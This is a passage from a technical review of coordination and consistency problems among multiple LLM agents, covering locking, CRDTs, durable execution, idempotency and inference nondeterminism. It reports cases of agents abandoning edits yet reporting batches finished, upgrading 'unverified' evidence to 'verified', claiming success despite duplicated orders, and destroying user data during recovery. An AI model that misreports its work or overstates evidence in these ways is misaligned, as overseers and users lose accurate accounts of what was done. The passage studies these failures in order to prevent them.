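| Three rounds before each move | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds before each move | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.53 |
| Prompt without a goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
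| Prompt to predict neighbours | 5.0% (0.9–23.6) | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait at times | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an order for taking forks | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers | 10.0% (3.5–25.6) | 1.11 |

A single round of messages didn't help because each message arrived one step late, after its sender had already moved. It may even do harm, since GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 episodes without messages and 13 of 20 with them. The model's actions matched its stated intentions only 29% of the time. With several rounds, the philosophers could agree on who would go first before anyone moved.

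The best prompt had even-numbered philosophers pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork first, so the five can never all hold a fork at once. The prompt to wait at times is a back-off rule, and it prevented deadlocks but caused many idle turns. The prompt to predict neighbours' actions also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to reach at once, so prediction may not account for all of the improvement.

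The result for ten philosophers doesn't apply well to agents that share a repository. Philosophers deadlock only when everyone at the table is waiting for a neighbor, so deadlock is less likely at a larger table. In a repository, two agents can deadlock over two files, and adding agents creates more pairs that can block each other.

### Training that rewarded empty plates

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested whether training helps by applying reinforcement learning to Qwen3-14B (*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*). The philosophers took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. The untrained model deadlocked in 26 of 30 five-player episodes (87%) and the trained model in 27 (90%). The average number of meals per episode fell from 0.5 to 0.2.

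This single run of 16 steps, with six episodes per step, is weak evidence about training in general. The method learns by comparing episodes in groups of three. At a deadlock rate of 87%, about two-thirds of the groups would contain only deadlocks and so offer little to learn from.

The reward was also a poor guide:

reward = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance of meals − 0.1 × share of idle moves.

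Throughput is the number of meals divided by the number of turns, and five philosophers take 25 turns in five rounds. Mistral-Small 24B had an average reward of 0.827 even though its philosophers never ate. GPT-5.4's philosophers ate about 1.4 meals per episode, but it scored only 0.454 because it deadlocked more often. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that the bonus for avoiding deadlock doesn't require anyone to eat.

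The formula also has the problem that it usually penalises eating. A meal takes three turns, two for the forks and one to eat, so nobody can eat twice in five rounds. The first meal adds 0.02 for throughput but subtracts 0.048 because the meal counts are now unequal. Eating lowers the reward unless at least four of the five philosophers eat. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved the most meals, about 2.6 per episode, but they slightly lowered its reward. Philosophers in a perfect livelock, endlessly picking up forks and putting them down again, would score 1.0, compared with Claude's 0.866.

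### Whether the protocol or the model decides

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude from DPBench that the protocol, not the model, causes the failure. When one paragraph giving an order for taking forks was added to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from deadlocking in 90% of episodes to deadlocking in none of 20, which is good evidence for this conclusion.

But models differ widely under the same protocol. In DPBench's simultaneous play, the intervals for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't overlap. In the training study, deadlock rates were 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for Qwen3-14B. The prompts in that study gave the fork numbers, so a model could have worked out the ordering rule for itself.

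Because those models took turns, they also had information that Lehmann and Rabin's proof excludes. Each philosopher saw both of its forks before moving, so one that moved late in the round could notice that a neighbour already had one of them and decide not to pick up the other. Whether it did so depended on the model.

How much the model's ability matters therefore depends on the protocol. It makes a large difference when there is no rule for breaking the symmetry. If the prompt contains a good rule, the model only has to follow it, but Cursor's agents often broke the locking rules in their prompts. Seeing no deadlocks in 20 episodes is also still compatible with a true deadlock rate of 16%. A lock manager that grants locks only in a fixed order prevents circular waiting whatever the model does. It can't make the agents finish their work, though, and Mistral's philosophers ate nothing even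 though they avoided most deadlocks.

Neither study tested GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 or later models. Newer models may be better at working out an ordering rule from the fork numbers. But the unanimous groups of GPT-6 Sol agents suggest that copies of a stronger model can still make the same choice at the same time.

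## A shared knowledge base written in prose

A fixed locking order prevents deadlock only if agents know in advance which items they will need. Agents that maintain a wiki usually don't, because they find the relevant pages by searching and reading. Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, ran into this problem with Foundation, a 2026 product that turns a team's agent sessions and company data into a wiki. In *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem*, Escriva explains how Chroma dealt with it. Both the account and the measurements come from Chroma.

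Many agents write to the wiki at once. Each takes a batch of new material, searches for relevant pages, reads some of them, and uses the material to update the ones it can improve. Processing a batch can take several minutes.

### Merging pages with git

An early version of Foundation merged the agents' edits with git, and Escriva reports that this approach wasted more finished work than anything else Chroma tried. An agent would work out an update, find that another agent had changed the page, and give up. One agent wrote, "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." Escriva describes eight such cases. Three agents gave up after repeated conflicts and four because their copy of the page was out of date. The eighth correctly concluded that the page no longer needed the update.

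Unlike a database program, an agent can decide that its update wasn't important and then report its batch as finished. Escriva doesn't say how many updates the agents attempted, so the eight cases show how work was lost but not how often.

Git works better for code than for prose because lines of code mostly match units of syntax, and most code edits are local. Agents editing prose, by contrast, summarise, reorganise and retract it. If one agent rewrites a paragraph while another adds a date to it, git reports a conflict even though the two changes may be compatible.

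### Locks without rollback

Chroma ruled out optimistic concurrency control because batches that run for minutes would often have to start again. Fission, its replacement for git, uses locks instead. An agent takes an exclusive lock on a page when first reading it, but doesn't lock pages that only appear in its search results. An earlier prototype let several agents hold read locks on the same page, which led to more aborts. Two agents that had both read a page and wanted to change it would block each other, as the agents on the Kubernetes cluster did.

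Fission prevents deadlock with a rule called wound-wait, which ranks batches by arrival time. If an agent's batch needs a page that an older batch has locked, it waits. If a younger batch holds the lock, the system aborts ("wounds") the younger batch and gives the lock to the older one. Batches therefore wait only for older batches, so the waits can't form a cycle. A wounded batch keeps its original arrival time when it retries, so it eventually becomes the oldest and can't be wounded again.

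Ordinary two-phase locking undoes a transaction's writes when it aborts, but Fission leaves them in place and the agent starts again from the current wiki. In one retry, an agent found a section on a disk failure from April 2026 already on a page. The section listed most of the agent's sources, so the agent concluded that it had already added this material.

A batch under Fission is not serializable as a unit, because other agents can read the wiki between an abort and the retry, when only some of the updates are there. If each attempt counts as a separate transaction, page reads and writes are still serializable, since each attempt follows the two-phase rule. Searches are not protected this way, so two agents can each search for a page about an incident, find none, and create one.

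Chroma accepts partly completed batches of edits because a correct edit is useful even without the rest. That holds only if the wiki is valid wherever an agent stops. Escriva reports that agents with a to-do tool usually order their edits safely, for example by adding content before linking to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, using Chroma's search model Context-1 as a helper, was good enough to handle the retries.

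Chroma wants to maximise what it calls goodput, the share of paid reasoning that survives instead of being discarded and redone after an abort:

goodput = reasoning whose results survive ÷ all reasoning paid for.

In the canary run under optimistic control, agent B had to do its task twice. About 50 of the two agents' 82 seconds of work was kept, a goodput of about 61% if time is used as a proxy for tokens.

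Escriva gives no goodput figure for Foundation with git or Fission. Fission should score well almost by definition, since it never removes a finished edit. But a wrong edit that stays in the wiki also counts as surviving, so goodput measures waste, not accuracy.

Escriva reports that when an abort arose from a wait to read a page, the aborted agent returned to that page in 39.7% of cases. Escriva takes this as a sign that the locks protected pages the agents needed. But in about 60% of cases the agent didn't return, so many aborts may have been unnecessary.

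### What "summarise this page" should produce

Escriva points out that Fission runs on top of a linearizable history. This guarantee covers the storage of the text but not its content.

Linearizability depends on a sequential specification. The operation "Replace the page with this text" has an exact one, because the next read must return that text. "Summarise this page" has no exact specification, because good summaries of the same page can differ in every sentence, and one agent may write a different summary each time.

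A specification can allow more than one result. For example, it might require a summary to be shorter than the page and to include every current fact. Checking the second requirement means deciding whether a sentence includes a given fact, and in practice another language model often does this. A looser specification is easier to check but guarantees less. If it accepts any fluent summary, it accepts one that omits a note another agent has just added.

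### Which edits commute

Even without an exact specification, we can ask which edits can safely happen in either order. Weihl (1988), in *Commutativity-Based Concurrency Control for Abstract Data Types*, used this question to decide which transactions could work on the same object at the same time. Two operations commute if both orders return the same results and leave the object in the same state. For example, adding two notes to a set commutes if each call returns only "done", but not if it returns the number of notes, since the agents could then tell who went first.

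Suppose agents have three notes about a company's billing service:

- 3 March: Billing runs on server Alpha.
- 5 March: Alpha has nightly backups.
- 9 March: Billing has moved to server Beta.

If the agents only add these notes to a set, all six possible arrival orders produce the same set. The dates show that the third note replaces the first, whichever arrived earlier.

Suppose the page holds the first two notes. Agent A has to add the third, and agent B has to replace the page with a summary. If A goes first, B can write that billing has run on Beta since 9 March and that there is no note about backups for Beta. If B goes first, it writes "Billing runs on Alpha, which has nightly backups", and A adds the third note below. The page then contradicts itself, and a reader could wrongly conclude that billing still has backups.

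Both pages come from serial runs, so serializability allows both. It rules out only a third outcome, in which B reads two notes, A adds a third note, and B then overwrites the page with a summary that omits that note. Anyone who wants the first page has to require that B go last, or that summaries keep their dates.

Other pairs of edits can be sorted in the same way:

| Operations | Commute? | Reason |
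|---|---|---|
| Add two dated notes to a set | Yes | The set is the same in either order |
| Add one note and retract another | Yes | They affect different items |
| Retract a note and summarise the page | No | After the summary, the note's content remains in the new text |
| Move a section and summarise its old page | No | The summary includes the section only if it goes first |

This suggests keeping the dated notes permanently and treating summaries as something an agent can rebuild from them. Agents could then add notes without locks. But an agent with a complete set of notes can still rely on outdated ones if it doesn't identify which are current. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed during the test. An agent with simple append-only memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

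### Copies that always agree

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) build on operations that commute. *Conflict-Free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory. Each agent edits its own copy, and the copies exchange updates in the background. CRDTs guarantee strong eventual consistency, which means that any two copies that have received the same updates are in the same state, whatever order the updates arrived in.

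For a set of notes that only grows, copies merge by taking the union, which obeys three laws:

A ∪ B = B ∪ A
(A ∪ B) ∪ C = A ∪ (B ∪ C)
A ∪ A = A

The first two laws make the order and grouping of merges irrelevant. The third means that receiving an update twice does no harm. Agents don't have to wait for locks or lose work to aborts. Meiklejohn describes the two database migrations numbered 267 as the kind of problem CRDTs were invented to solve. A CRDT could have kept both migrations, but someone would still have had to decide which to run first.

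A CRDT for text gives each character its own identifier, so that all copies can apply the same insertions and deletions. Suppose a page reads "Billing runs on Alpha." Agent A replaces "Alpha" with "Beta". Meanwhile, agent B, which still has the old version, adds "To restart billing, log in to Alpha." Every copy ends up with the same text, but the restart instructions are wrong: "Billing runs on Beta. To restart billing, log in to Alpha."

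The merge can go wrong even when both agents make the same correction. If each deletes "Alpha" and inserts "Beta", a typical text CRDT keeps both insertions, so the page reads "Billing runs on BetaBeta."

In *CodeCRDT*, Pugachev (2025) tested the approach on small web applications, with up to five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents writing in one shared document. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, and the others filled them in. Pugachev ran each of six tasks 50 times in parallel and 50 times in sequence, for 600 runs. The copies converged every time, and nobody had to resolve a merge by hand.

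Parallel runs took 13% longer on average, 68.9 seconds compared with 60.9. The results ranged from 21% faster for a tic-tac-toe game to 39% slower for a program that displays algorithms. Pugachev attributes the slowdowns mainly to the amount of code, since parallel agents wrote 82% to 189% more on the three tasks that slowed down. Parallel work was faster per character on five of the six tasks, but that matters little unless the extra code was useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also graded the programs, scored the parallel ones 25% higher for performance but 7.7% lower for code quality.

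Some agents declared the same thing twice or used incompatible types, and the merge could not detect these semantic conflicts. Pugachev inspected 60 runs and estimated that 5% to 10% had such conflicts, but also gave figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones without explaining the discrepancy. The published error rates and code lengths imply roughly 7 to 72 compiler errors per program in parallel runs and 60 to 114 in sequential runs. Agreement between copies therefore did not show that the code worked, but most of the errors probably had little to do with concurrency.

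Agents in CodeCRDT claim a gap by writing their name, waiting 50 milliseconds, and reading it again. Pugachev argues that only one agent can win each gap, but the proof holds only if all copies have converged by the second read. Updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive, and 5% took 200 or more, so two agents could still start on the same gap.

### Judging a run from its records

Checking whether the agents used the wiki correctly requires the history of their reads and writes. The wiki's final contents may not show a mistake, just as the final value of x doesn't always reveal a lost update.

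In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the history a judge needs. They define execution consistency by the duties a task creates for agents that share information. For example, an agent that learns that an approval has been revoked may have to cancel an order by a deadline. A run can be compliant, violating or, if the evidence is incomplete, undetermined.

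The researchers collected 450 pairs of runs from three benchmarks. Human annotators found that 398 pairs contained one compliant and one violating run. The researchers then removed one type of evidence from each pair's records:

- whether an agent received an update
- whether its action depended on that update
- whether it had authority to act
- whether the task allowed it to use an old version
- whether a repair was still in place at the deadline

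After the removal, 328 of the 398 pairs (82%) had identical records, up from 4 before. Restoring the evidence made 321 of the 328 distinguishable again. In one pair, both runs repaired a server's security settings, but a later rollback undid the repair in one of them. Without the evidence about the deadline, both records showed only a successful repair.

A better model can't solve this problem. The two runs in each pair have identical records, so any judge that gives the same answer to the same record must be wrong about one of them, unless it answers "undetermined". The 82% doesn't measure how often ordinary records are inadequate, because the researchers deliberately removed evidence that bore on the verdict, but the experiment shows that correct notes can't establish that agents acted on them. An agent may therefore have failed to do what it should even if the wiki contains no contradictions,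 though a contradiction may prove that something went wrong.

This is not a fault in linearizability, because the history of the approval record can be the same whether or not the agent cancels the order. A specification that also covered orders could require the cancellation, but it would be difficult to write that specification and to record enough to check it.

The same study examined 360 logs from natural runs and found violations in 43. In 29 of them an agent made an unsupported assumption, and in 8 it presented weak evidence as stronger than it was, for instance by changing "unverified" to "verified". None of the 43 had conflicting writes or stale information as its main fault. Most of the violations came from a collection of failed runs, so these figures don't show how common such faults are. But they are consistent with Khan's failure to find stale generations in the MAST logs. Overstated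 evidence in notes may therefore be a bigger threat to a wiki than simultaneous edits.

CAVERT, the team's diagnostic tool, uses language models to work out from a log who received what and how they used it, then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. It judged 87.1% of 720 runs correctly, compared with 80.6% for a language model given the duties in its prompt. In a separate test, CAVERT's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 97.9% when the researchers supplied the correct facts instead of having models extract them. Most of its errors in that test therefore came from reconstructing events, which is a good reason for software to record receipt and use as they happen.

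### Turning prose back into records

In the March 2026 position paper that compares agent memory to computer architecture, Yu and colleagues (a different team) divide the consistency problem in two. The first part is when and in what order an agent's writes become visible to others, which processor designers already have precise models for. The second is what an agent should do when it reads notes that conflict or are out of date. Processor models help less here because the conflict depends on what the notes mean. They don't propose a formal definition for either part.

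Two later systems deal with conflicting notes by storing facts as records with a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "billing, server, Beta". This restores a sequential specification for those facts, since the system can define when a new value for the same subject and attribute replaces the old one. Explanations and advice are harder to fit into this form.

Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, their own commercial service MemClaw, in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Under MemClaw's strongest write setting, the first search after a write returned the new note in all eight timing tests. They also submitted 200 pairs of contradictory notes. MemClaw accepted both notes in 90 of the pairs, and each time it marked the older note as outdated within about six seconds.

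In the other 110 pairs, MemClaw rejected at least one note. It filters out duplicates before it checks for contradictions, and "the region is A" looks almost the same as "the region is B", so it can reject a correction for resembling the error. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of the rejections, so the rate may be lower in practice. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking structured notes for contradictions before filtering out duplicates.

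*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates writing a note from committing to it as a belief. A new note is tentative until MemTX has checked its evidence, its dates, whether it conflicts with other notes, and whether it depends on a withdrawn one. MemTX also blocks irreversible tool calls while it detects tentative notes missing from the agent's snapshot.

On the main test of 90 cases, MemTX had the highest success rate with Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. With GPT-5.4-mini it scored 92.2%, and the next best system scored 81.1%. With GPT-5.5 it came second, at 75.6% against 77.8%, a statistical tie. Li and colleagues built the cases around the faults that MemTX is meant to handle, so its lead is unsurprising and less informative than its failures on a harder set of cases.

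In some of these cases, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated note because a newer one had been committed since the agent's snapshot. The agent then resubmitted the outdated note in a new transaction. The new snapshot already included the newer note, so MemTX compared the authority of the sources instead of treating the old note as late. With three of the five models, every system tested let the outdated note through this way. A database program recomputes its write from fresh data when it retries, but an agent can resubmit a conclusion still in its context.

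In other cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source. MemTX can apply a note's restrictions to anything derived from it, but only if the connection is recorded. All nine systems failed every one of these cases with every model. Software could instead treat every summary as depending on everything the agent has read. That would catch the undeclared source, but one private note in an agent's context could then make all of that agent's later summaries private.

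## Restarting a failed agent: nondeterminism and replay

Chroma can let an interrupted batch restart from the current wiki because a partial update is usually still useful. Restarting is riskier when an agent is making a purchase. Suppose an agent ordering a gift from an online shop adds the item to the cart, creates a delivery address, and crashes while placing the order. The cart and address changes persist, but the order may or may not exist, so restarting the agent could result in a second order.

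An ordinary programming error can cause the same trouble. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied AppWorld agents that write short programs containing several calls. If a program fails on its third call, the first two have already taken effect, and the agent continues by writing a new program. In a sample covering ten models, database checks confirmed that 145 failed programs had left partial work behind. In 30 of the 143 cases where the outcome could be judged, the agent went on to do harm that remained at the end of the run. Weighted to represent all the recorded failures, that is about one recovery in four, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

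In 20 of the 30 cases, the agent repeated something it had already done. In four cases, it destroyed data, for instance by emptying a cart the user had filled before the run. In the other six, it made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product, which it might have done even without a failure. Most of the cases came from gpt-oss-20b, gpt-4-turbo and gpt-4o, so the rate is a poor guide to current models.

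### Recovery by repeating the same steps

A database writes each change to a log before changing the stored data. After a crash, it uses the log to reapply the changes of committed transactions and undo the rest. It doesn't rerun the program that computed the values. If the log contains "x becomes 220", reapplying that entry sets x to 220 however the program arrived at the number.

Other systems log commands instead of results, so they need determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. In a replicated state machine, described in a 1990 tutorial by Schneider, several copies of a service start in the same state and run the same commands in the same order. If x is 100 and every copy runs "add 10" and then "double", every copy reaches 220, and any of them can take over if another fails. Calvin, a 2012 database design, uses the same principle. Its replicas agree on a list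 of transaction requests in advance, and each runs the list itself. A crashed machine can recover by rerunning the requests from a saved copy of its state.

If the command is "set x to a sensible budget" instead of "double", and a language model carries it out, one copy may write 200 and another 250, even though both received the same commands in the same order. A rerun after a crash may also produce a different value, because a log of requests doesn't contain the model's decisions.

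### Why a model's output varies at temperature zero

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it doesn't sample and so should produce the same text each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

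The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding drops the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and its chips divide up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different numbers when the server is busy.

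The most likely token usually stays the same. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the new token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time and then again in batches. The two outputs for each request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but most pairs had almost nothing in common after the first difference.

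Server operators can remove this variation. Thinking Machines fixed the order of additions for all batch sizes, and all 1,000 answers were identical. With this change, a test workload on a smaller Qwen model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for another inference program. In 50 trials, one test produced 18 different outputs normally and only one in deterministic mode.

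Enforcing determinism can slow a whole batch considerably even if only a few requests need it. Gond and colleagues found that one such request in a batch of eleven cut the batch's throughput from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their system generates text at full speed, recomputes it in fixed-size windows, and returns to the last matching token if the two versions differ. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead pads batches to a constant size during generation, which gave 15% to 324% more throughput than fixing the order of additions.

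Operators thus accept variation at temperature 0 in exchange for speed, though the slowdown from avoiding it is shrinking. But CoRun's guarantee holds only if the model weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work among chips stay the same. An agent that uses a commercial service cannot control most of these.

Restarting the shopping agent from the beginning wouldn't be safe even if inference were deterministic. Determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input, and the cart now contains an item that wasn't there when the first attempt began. The agent will read different tool responses and may form a different plan.

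### What holds without determinism

A recorded history can still be tested for serializability, whether a fixed program, a person or a randomly sampled model chose the values.

Khan's model treats an agent's output as a fixed function of what the agent read, but none of the computer-checked proofs about stale generations uses that assumption, because they allow an operation to write any value. The detector therefore finds every stale generation in a recorded history, and the verified methods prevent stale generations, even when the agents' outputs are random.

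Even when we know that an agent acted on an outdated value, we need determinism to infer that it would have acted differently on the current one. A nondeterministic agent might have written the same thing after a fresh read. If someone reruns it with the fresh value and gets a different decision, the difference may be due to chance. Separating the effect of the stale value from chance takes many runs with each value. Suppose an agent approves a purchase 70% of the time at the old price and 60% at the new one. The stale read then raised the probability of approval by ten percentage points, but nobody can tell whether it changed the decision in any particular run.

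Nondeterminism breaks every method that substitutes a second execution for the first. These methods include recovering a crashed agent by running it again, keeping replicas identical by giving them the same requests, and assuming that a retry will do the same job as the attempt it replaces.

### Durable execution

Serializability theory treats a random draw as a private read, which suggests recording those reads so that a second execution gets the same values. Durable execution does this for agents. The software around the model logs every model output and tool response. After a crash, it restarts the agent's control program from the beginning and answers each request from the log until it reaches the end of the log.

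For the gift, the log might contain:

1. Model output: add item 17 to the cart.
2. Shop's response: added.
3. Model output: create a delivery address.
4. Shop's response: address 52 created.
5. Model output: place the order, using address 52.

On restart, the control program asks for the model's first decision and gets entry 1 from the log, without running the model. When it then tries to add the item, it gets entry 2 instead, so no second item goes into the cart. After entry 5 there is nothing left to replay, and the agent continues live with the same context it had before the crash.

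In a Django example from Mraz and colleagues, agent T2 crashes after reasoning through several possible edits but before writing any. The repository is unharmed, but without a log, T2's successor has to redo the reasoning. They class an agent's context as impossible to reproduce, because it came from earlier model output. With a log, the successor can reuse that output instead of generating it again. *Agentic Transaction* proposes an append-only record of model interactions, tool calls and file versions for recovery.

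This scheme works even if the model's output is random, but the control program must repeat the same steps during replay. If it branches on the current time, or a developer has changed its code since the crash, it may request a different tool call from the one whose response is in the log. Temporal, a durable-execution system, can tie a run to the version of the code it started with.

### A crash between an effect and its log entry

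Suppose the shop accepts the order and the crash comes before the software has logged the shop's response. The log ends at entry 5, exactly as it would if the request had never left. Sending the request again may order two gifts, and skipping it may order none. The software can't avoid this by writing the log entry earlier or later, because the order and the entry are separate writes in separate systems and a crash can always fall between them. (If both were in one database, a single transaction could cover them.)

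The usual protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the software sends with the request. The shop stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the shop returns the stored result without processing the request again. Software that logs the key before its first attempt can therefore resend the request safely.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking whether the order exists before sending it again can't work in general. After a timeout, the request may be lost, or it may be delayed and still on its way. Until it arrives, every check will show no order in either case. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must at some point send it again. It will do the same when the request is merely delayed, since it has seen the same things. If the delay is long enough, both requests go through. Waiting solves the problem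 only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, which few do. With a key, the delayed request and the retry share an identifier, so only one takes effect.

Li tested nine recent models from five providers over 25,930 episodes in simulated services. The strongest models duplicated a request in only 0.5% of episodes when it had gone through and only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying, but they duplicated it in 56% of episodes when it was still on its way. Letting every write accept a key reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% overall. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry. The agent reported the task as completed in 90% of all episodes with a duplicate.

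Trofimov and Novikov had less success with keys chosen by the model. In a 17-episode pilot with gpt-oss-20b, the keys didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave the same operation a new identifier when it rewrote its program. Resending one call, as Li's agents did, is probably easier than recognising the same operation in a new program, and gpt-oss-20b is also a small model.

The software can choose the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it from the agent's identity, the action, its contents and a time period. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) uses selected parameters and returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours. These keys change if the agent rewords its request, and a retry after the period ends can take effect again. They can also block repeats that the task needs. Trofimov and Novikov calculated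 that matching requests by content would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of their 30 harmful recoveries. It would also have matched necessary writes in 30 episodes, for example when an agent cleared a cart and had to add the same product again.

A key based on position in the durable log, such as "run 8, step 5", avoids both problems during replay because the software copies the request from the log. The key stops helping once the agent abandons the logged plan and writes a new one.

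In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at chosen points, using 96 saved responses from two models labelled glm-5-3-flash and deepseek-v4-1-flash. In 200 tests of crashes and repeated requests, simpler designs repeated an effect 117 times and the full design never did. Xu then kept the idempotency keys but removed reconciliation, the step in which the software queries the outside service to find out what happened. No effect occurred twice, but after all 100 crashes that followed an effect, the software could not determine whether the action had happened.

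That ambiguity is partly a design choice, because Xu's software reports an unfinished action as uncertain instead of sending it again. Li's argument implies that resending it with the same key would resolve the uncertainty if the service honours keys. The full design ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one. Because Xu fixed the model's responses in advance, the experiment tests the logging but not whether a restarted model would make the same request.

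### When timing changes the odds

If tasks are random, a serial order has a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single outcome. Suppose x starts at 1, agent A sets x to 0 or 2 with equal probability, and agent B reads it. B reads 1 if it goes first and 0 or 2 if A goes first, so the average value it reads is 1 in either order.

Now suppose the tasks overlap and a scheduler has access to A's choice before A writes it. If A has chosen 0, the scheduler runs A's write before B's read, and if A has chosen 2, it runs B's read first. Every run is serializable, but B now reads 0 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of ½. Serializability restricts what can happen in each run, but not how often each outcome occurs over many runs.

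This could happen with agents without anyone intending it, although that is inferred, not measured. If A's model takes longer to write its answer when it chooses 2, B will read before A writes more often in those runs. Retries can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent picks a quick plan or a slow plan with equal probability, and picks again after each restart. If the quick plan never conflicts and the slow plan conflicts half the time, each attempt commits the quick plan with probability ½ and the slow one with probability ¼, so two-thirds of committed runs use the quick plan.

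Golab, Higham and Woelfel found a subtler version of the problem in linearizable objects (*Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, 2011). In their example, a shared register holds 1. One process writes 2, flips a coin, and then writes 0 or 2. Another process reads the register once. If every operation is instantaneous, a read before both writes returns 1, a read between them returns 2, and a read after them returns 0 or 2. Even a scheduler that sees the coin can't push the average value read below 1, because the first write has already replaced the 1 before the coin is flipped.

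But a real register may be built from smaller steps. Golab and colleagues take a known linearizable design that uses three bits, numbered 0 to 2. The value is the number of the lowest bit that is on. A writer turns on the bit for its value and then turns off the lower ones. A reader scans upward to the first bit that is on, then scans back down in case a lower one has come on in the meantime. Consider this schedule:

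1. The reader scans upward, finds bit 0 off and bit 1 on, and pauses.
2. The writer writes 2, flips the coin, and writes 0 or 2.
3. The reader scans back down. If the coin gave 0, bit 0 is now on and the reader returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1.

The average is now ½. Both results are linearizable, since 1 is consistent with a read before the two writes and 0 with a read after them. But which order applies depends on a coin flipped while the read was under way. The schedule doesn't depend on the outcome of the flip, so the scheduler doesn't need access to it.

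Strong linearizability rules this out. It requires that later events only add operations to the end of the order already assigned. When the coin is flipped, the first write is already in the order. Either the read comes before that write and will return 1 whatever the coin shows, or the read can no longer return 1.

Golab and colleagues prove that a scheduler that immediately sees every coin flip gains no advantage when strongly linearizable objects replace instantaneous ones, and that in general no weaker condition guarantees this. Like ordinary linearizability, strong linearizability is local. Compare-and-swap, the operation behind git's rule for accepting pushes, is enough to build a strongly linearizable version of any object. They also prove that no equally general condition exists for a weaker scheduler, which sees a process's coin flip only when that process performs its next shared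 operation.

Their theorems concern algorithms with explicit coin flips, so applying them to language models is again an inference. Problems are most likely with a tool that works in several steps, such as one that lists a cluster's deployments page by page while another agent's model is still generating its next change. A tool that assigns each operation its place in a single log as the operation happens should avoid the problem.

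### Resuming with new prompts, models and policies

A durable log restores an agent's earlier work, but the resources the agent uses may have changed by the time it resumes. Mozafari describes a compliance agent that collects evidence about a supplier and then pauses for human approval. While it waits, the operators publish a stricter policy and rebuild the search index for a new embedding model (the model that turns text into numbers for searching). The agent resumes with its old findings and the new resources. Every call succeeds, but the final report mixes the two policies.

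Mozafari treats each such update as a concurrent write and proposes semantic isolation, a set of rules for which versions of prompts, models, indexes, policies and tools a workflow may use. (*Agentic Transaction* uses the same phrase for keeping agents' tasks and workspaces separate.) The rules combine three guarantees: a resource keeps the version the workflow first used, all versions in use are compatible, and subagents and resumed runs inherit both restrictions. Four anomalies can occur without them:

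| Anomaly | Example | Levels that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic read skew | The agent uses one policy before the pause and another after it | Semantic Read Committed, Compatible Read |
| Compatibility skew | A new embedding model searches an index built for the old one | Semantic Read Committed, Repeatable Semantic Read |
| Context escape | A subagent starts with the new policy when it should have inherited the old one | Semantic Read Committed |
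| Merge skew | Two branches use different policies, and the workflow combines their results | All except Semantic Snapshot Isolation |

The strictest level, Semantic Snapshot Isolation, suits a compliance report, which needs one consistent basis. A weaker level may be better for a research assistant if it allows the use of the newest compatible resources.

To find out whether the problem can arise in practice, Mozafari examined the 100 most popular public codebases that run LangGraph. Of the 54 with durable workflows, four (7.4%) combined saved state with resources that could change and had no visible way of pinning the version. This shows that the conditions for the problem exist in a few projects, but not that any of them has produced a wrong result.

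Mozafari's prototype, SemIso, prevented all four anomalies in controlled LangGraph workflows, and its checks took less than a tenth of a millisecond in 95% of cases. Recording the exact version of every resource at the start also prevented all four, and SemIso did better only when the agent discovered a tool partway through. A list of versions may therefore be enough for a workflow whose resources are known in advance. Semantic isolation covers only resources that the workflow reads, and Mozafari leaves workflows that change shared memory or act on outside systems to future work.

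### Replicating beliefs and rolling them back

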